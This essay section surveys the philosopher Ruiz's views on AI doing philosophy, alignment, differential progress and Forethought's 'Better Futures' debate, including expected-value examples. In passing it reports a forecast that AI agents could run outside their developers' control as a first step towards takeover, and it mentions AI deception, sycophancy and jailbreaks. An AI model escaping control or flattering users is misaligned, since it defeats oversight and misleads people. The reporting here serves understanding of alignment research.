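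Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions like this "conceptual" in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, meaning that the questions have no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving them, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Whether a set of axioms is inconsistent isn't a conceptual question in this sense, so the consistency tests Ruiz wants are the easier part of the job.

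For the harder part, they suggest rating arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that one objection to it is central and another is irrelevant. The team collected 951 critiques of 442 positions and rated them for strength, correctness, clarity and other qualities. They then tested how well language models' ratings matched the human ones.

One position in the dataset is a joke derivation of "ought" from "is". Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim is introduced by the premise that all her beliefs are true. Three human raters scored the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1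 out of 1, while Anthropic's model Opus 4 scored it at 0.9.

More capable models generally did better, though reasoning longer before answering usually didn't help. AI has improved a lot since those tests, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more lasting problem is that the tests measured models against human ratings, which may contain mistakes. Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and a model that matched hers perfectly would also repeat any mistakes she made.

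Human judgements about cases are also unstable. *Knowledge Versus Understanding* (2024) discusses the Footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. People who consider this dilemma before similar ones give consistent answers more often, so their consistency may come from the order of the questions rather than from insight. Ruiz's proposal could help here, since an AI could present the cases in every order and find out which judgements stay the same.

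In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The essay rates current models as worse at philosophy than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates. One of its proposals assumes that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Philosophers would grade the quality of AIs' reasoning, not whether they agreed with its conclusions. The resulting better AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on.

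The researcher Carl Shulman has another proposal. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasting questions, and then trust those AIs on philosophy too.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that both plans might fail. The ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, and reflection might make an AI's beliefs more coherent without correcting its starting points. In the population example, for instance, three AIs could each adopt a different theory from the table and all be perfectly consistent and excellent at forecasting. One reader suggested also asking whether the norms the AIs follow are plausible in themselves, but somebody would have to judge that.

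The task might be easier if the constructivism of Ruiz's undergraduate thesis is right, since Bentham's Bulldog thinks what people would care about in hypothetical circumstances is verifiable. Some of it surely is, but nobody can observe what fully informed and impartial people would choose.

AI could still be very useful to philosophers without settling any of this. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI could affect the field about as much as the invention of writing did. A more direct test is under way. In *AI Philosophy Competition*, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley (2026) invited essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how the entrant produced it, and offered $11,000 in prizes. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. The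 judges are human philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves.

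## What does Ruiz say about AI alignment and the long-term future?

Ruiz thinks AI developers should put safety ahead of new capabilities, and that researchers should use AI to help with safety work. On the long-term future, he thinks people should make society reliably better rather than aim for the best possible outcome. He has argued for this view in some detail, but he offered his views on AI safety as a layman.

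### Safety before capabilities

Ruiz's main comments on alignment are replies to readers of *PhD on Moral Progress*, his bibliography review. They probably date from December 2023, since one reader treats 2123 as a century away. That reader asked whether civilisation would be better equipped to handle alignment in a hundred years, and suggested that slowing AI down might lower the risk of a runaway system and leave more time to prepare defences, but might also prolong a dangerous period and let malicious actors catch up.

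Ruiz answered that runaway AI was at that point a greater risk than malicious actors catching up. He couldn't say by how much, because he didn't know how well Chinese labs were doing, and he didn't know how to weigh either risk against the reader's other points. He suggested that someone build a rough numerical model.

Ruiz wanted to shift effort from capabilities towards safety for some years or decades, until researchers had worked out alignment, and then shift it back. He didn't want to stop capabilities work. He saw technical alignment as the bottleneck, either because too few people work on it or because people aren't clever enough to solve it without AI. So he hoped developers would build advanced language models slowly and carefully, before anyone built a dangerous general AI, and that researchers would use those models to work on alignment. This plan needs capabilities research to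 go far enough to produce useful assistants but not much further, and Ruiz doesn't say how to recognise that point.

The case for putting safety first comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose talk Ruiz recommends in the same comment and summarises in his 2024 post. As Ruiz reports it, Ord argues that speeding up every kind of progress equally wouldn't change humanity's total welfare. People would enjoy higher welfare sooner, but they would also get dangerous AI and engineered pandemics sooner, so extinction would come sooner too. It would help to speed up protective advances relative to dangerous ones, which is called differential progress.

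In an invented example, a technology for engineering pandemics will arrive in thirty years and a reliable defence in forty. If all research speeds up and both arrive five years earlier, people are still exposed for ten years. If only the defence speeds up and arrives fifteen years earlier, it is ready five years before the pandemic technology.

Ord's argument assumes that the date of extinction depends on the pace of research. An asteroid would arrive on the same day regardless of that pace, and general progress would improve people's chances of deflecting it. So the argument matters most to people who expect the danger to come from new technology.

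Ruiz counts moral and social progress as protective, along with safety technology. This is awkward for him because he thinks economic and technological changes caused most moral improvement in the past. If they still drive it, holding back technology could also hold back moral progress. He partly acknowledges this, warning that new technologies and economic arrangements affect moral beliefs in ways nobody can yet predict.

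Another reader of the review, who had become interested in moral progress through AI safety, wanted AI systems that keep improving morally, so that the present generation's values don't shape the future. Ruiz replied that AI was outside his project and his expertise, and that he had no new insights about alignment. But he said he would be excited to see social scientists or computer modellers apply theories of cultural evolution to AI, so that its values could evolve instead of staying fixed.

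In a 2024 post, Ruiz warns against locking in fixed values, which could preserve today's mistakes. Few people now would want their ancestors to have made racist or sexist values permanent. But selection favours ideas that spread, which needn't be good. An AI's values might evolve towards whatever pleases its users, for example. Ruiz similarly says that most of the mechanisms behind human moral progress would serve a bad movement equally well. Somebody would still have to decide which changes in an AI's values to encourage.

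By the summer of 2026 Ruiz was discussing AI forecasts on the EA Forum. He read Ajeya Cotra as predicting that within six months AI agents would probably be capable of a "rogue deployment", meaning that they could run outside their developers' control. He stressed that this would be the first step towards a takeover, not the takeover itself. He didn't give a forecast of his own.

### Has AI helped with alignment?

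Ruiz's hope that AI would help has come true for problems that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each failure while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures, including on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

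Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. The researchers had only one attempt, so the experiment doesn't compare the agents with a human team that can run a test, learn from it and try again. Still, Ruiz worried in 2023 that there were too few people to do this work, and agents that do better than an expert can in a working day would ease that shortage a great deal.

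This weakness matters because a bad proposal can look convincing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Alignment includes many fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. If AI agents make systematic errors on those tasks, neither people nor other agents may notice, and developers could release a more capable system, wrongly believing it is safe. Finding no solution would be less dangerous in one respect, because the developers would know they had failed.

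In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, on the EA Forum, contributors disagreed about when to pause AI development. One thought an international pause might do ten times as much good if it came once AI was capable enough to help solve the remaining problems. Another wanted a pause now, fearing that AI would speed up maths and coding much more than philosophy and long-term strategy, where training data are scarce and feedback is slow. Ruiz's plan depends on the first contributor being right that AI can help solve the remaining problems, though he proposed shifting effort rather than pausing.

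### Easygoing and fussy views

In that thread, Ruiz wrote about what people should aim for if humanity survives. The thread was part of the forum's week on Better Futures, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought. Tremlett (2026) announced the week on 20 April in *Better Futures Highlight Week* and invited questions for the philosopher Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with William MacAskill.

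One of them, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, scores extinction at 0 and the "best feasible future" at 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The paper scores other futures by comparing them to gambles, so a future scores 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Any future above 0.5 counts as mostly great.

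If humanity survives, many possible futures are mostly great on an easygoing view of value. On a fussy view very few are, perhaps under 1%, unless people try much harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, nature recovers, and animals suffer very little. An easygoing person would call this mostly great, but a total utilitarian might call it a tiny fraction of what was possible, because humanity could have filled other galaxies with happy beings. If value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

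The value of a future may also be the product of several factors, so that failing on one destroys most of the value. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors such as happiness, freedom and the treatment of digital minds. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02.

Forethought argues that most views that cap how good a future can be are fussy too, though they look more easygoing. If the cap applies to the whole universe, humanity's part is so small that value still grows roughly in proportion to what humanity does. If the cap applies only to humanity's contribution, and the view counts good and bad things separately, then one bad star system among 10<sup>22</sup> good ones could remove more than half of the future's value. Forethought identifies one easygoing kind of capped view, which lets good things offset bad ones before applying the cap, but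 considers it implausible.

Ruiz accepts that most plausible views are fussy, including the total hedonistic utilitarianism he leans towards. In another comment he uses this to explain why longtermists might work on problems other than extinction. Survival secures most of the future's value if an easygoing view is right, but on a fussy view, early decisions about digital minds or the resources of space could permanently lose most of it even if nobody dies. Another, more mundane reason he gives is that longtermists are mostly philosophers with no special expertise in aligning AI.

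### The island and the ship

*No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an island. Ruiz prefers to think of society as the ship, drifting through better and worse regions of an uncharted sea. In this picture, people should improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better regions.

He calls his version of this "moral niche construction". Biologists use "niche construction" for organisms changing their own environment, as beavers do when they build dams. Ruiz wants people to reshape institutions, technologies and even their own moral psychology so that society tends to improve. His examples of how to do this include biological enhancement and AI moral decision-makers, but he doesn't say which decisions the AIs would make or who would choose their values. An essay on handing moral decisions to AI, published in Forethought's newsletter, lists dangers including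 power grabs, lock-in and AIs that don't reflect enough on ethics. Moorhouse sees no reason in principle why AIs couldn't reason morally, but he takes seriously the worry that they would learn to tell people what they want to hear. AI moral decision-makers would therefore need a good deal of alignment work before people could use them as Ruiz suggests.

Ruiz concedes that the ship will probably never reach the island. But he thinks people who aim for the island will probably miss it too, citing Forethought's own arguments. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that a narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet powered flight is common because engineers aimed at it. But they doubt that most powerful people will come to understand what is good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They find it more plausible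 that a minority will, and that this minority will trade with everyone else, though threats and extortion could wipe out the gains from that trade.

Ruiz asks why we shouldn't choose the approach that makes things better along the way, if both will probably miss their goal. He wonders whether the case for the island is a kind of fanaticism, in which a huge possible reward justifies a plan that will almost certainly fail.

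In an invented example, society starts at a value of 10. Local improvement raises it to 60 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it at 10, so its expected value is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55. Aiming for the best future reaches a value of V with probability 0.1 and otherwise drops society to 5, so its expected value is 0.1V + 4.5. Aiming for the best future has the higher expected value only if V is more than 505.

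Someone with an easygoing view might set V at 100, which gives the ambitious plan an expected value of 14.5, so it loses badly. Someone with a fussy view might set V at a million. The ambitious plan then wins by a factor of about 1,800, and it would still win if its chance of success fell to just over 1 in 20,000. Society would then have given up a 90% chance of multiplying its present value by six, and would almost certainly end up at half that value. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a similar case, in which someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity would prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

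The example is uncomfortable for Ruiz because he grants fussiness and leans towards total utilitarianism, which together make V enormous. Both plans will probably miss, but that isn't enough to justify the ship, since expected value also depends on how much each plan could gain. He needs to show that aiming for the island barely raises the chance of reaching it, or that people shouldn't always maximise expected value.

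Moorhouse agreed with much of Ruiz's comment. He said the island metaphor is misleading in some ways, because people can ask how life on the ship is going before it arrives, the line between success and failure may not be sharp, and the value of the voyage may depend on its course. He then separated two worries. The first is that the plan most likely to produce a great future might have a lower expected value than other plans, for instance if it meant giving a few people enormous power and hoping they chose well. He found this plausible, but said nobody thinks people should maximise the chance of a great future whatever the downsides. He said that asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is meant as a rule of thumb for finding the action with the highest expected value.

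The other worry is that the action with the highest expected value could be a long shot. Moorhouse was sympathetic to this too. He replied that the series doesn't claim we should always maximise expected value, so someone could accept the sums above and still refuse the gamble. This answers the charge of fanaticism against the essays, but people who do maximise expected value, as many utilitarians try to, would still have to take the long shot.

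Moorhouse hoped that in practice the two approaches would lead to similar recommendations, such as preventing any small group from gaining too much power. In the example, they would if a society at 60 then had a 12% chance of going on to V. Local improvement would have a 10.8% chance of reaching V overall, slightly more than the direct attempt, and would be the better plan however large V was. MacAskill recommends something close to this. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he favours "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, over pursuing one narrow ideal.

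Ruiz replied with a point from Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Sometimes the nearest peak lies in the opposite direction from the highest one, so each step towards the nearest peak takes society further from the highest. Suppose that letting people own digital minds made everyone else much richer. Society might reach 60 quickly, but the owners would then have strong reasons to resist giving those minds rights, and the 12% chance of going further might fall to almost nothing. In cases like this, people who care about the long-term future have to choose between the two approaches.

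Choosing the nearer peak needn't be a tragedy. In the same thread, Moorhouse told another contributor that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be far better than today's world, and that all its joy and freedom would be real.

### Does moral realism affect alignment?

Other writers connect metaethics and alignment directly. In *Moral Realism and AI Alignment* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld sorts versions of realism by what they imply about AI. Building an AI to look for moral truths makes sense only if such truths can be discovered, which some realists doubt. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that evolutionary debunking arguments make the alignment problem harder to define and to solve. They favour a "parliamentary" approach. Moorhouse and MacAskill see obstacles to moral convergence whether or not realism is true. If it is true, the correct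 view may be too alien to motivate people, and if it is false, people who start from different values probably won't converge on the very specific ones that a near-best future needs.

Ruiz does not link moral realism to AI alignment or the long-term future in his known writings. One of his 2026 comments discusses what follows if "the true moral view" is fussy. That phrase sounds realist, but a constructivist could use it too.

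Any connection between his metaethics and alignment is therefore an inference. If evolution and culture distort moral intuitions, as he argued in his 2021 thesis, then an AI that learns ethics from human judgements will probably learn the distortions too, which would be a reason to want AI values that can change. If he is still a constructivist, he would presumably want them to change by whatever procedure determines moral truth, and not simply by competition between ideas. The ship picture fits his attempt to describe progress without assuming moral truths, since a crew can agree that one region is better than another by standards they share. But a realist could take the same approach, and many realists who doubt that anyone can identify the best future probably would.
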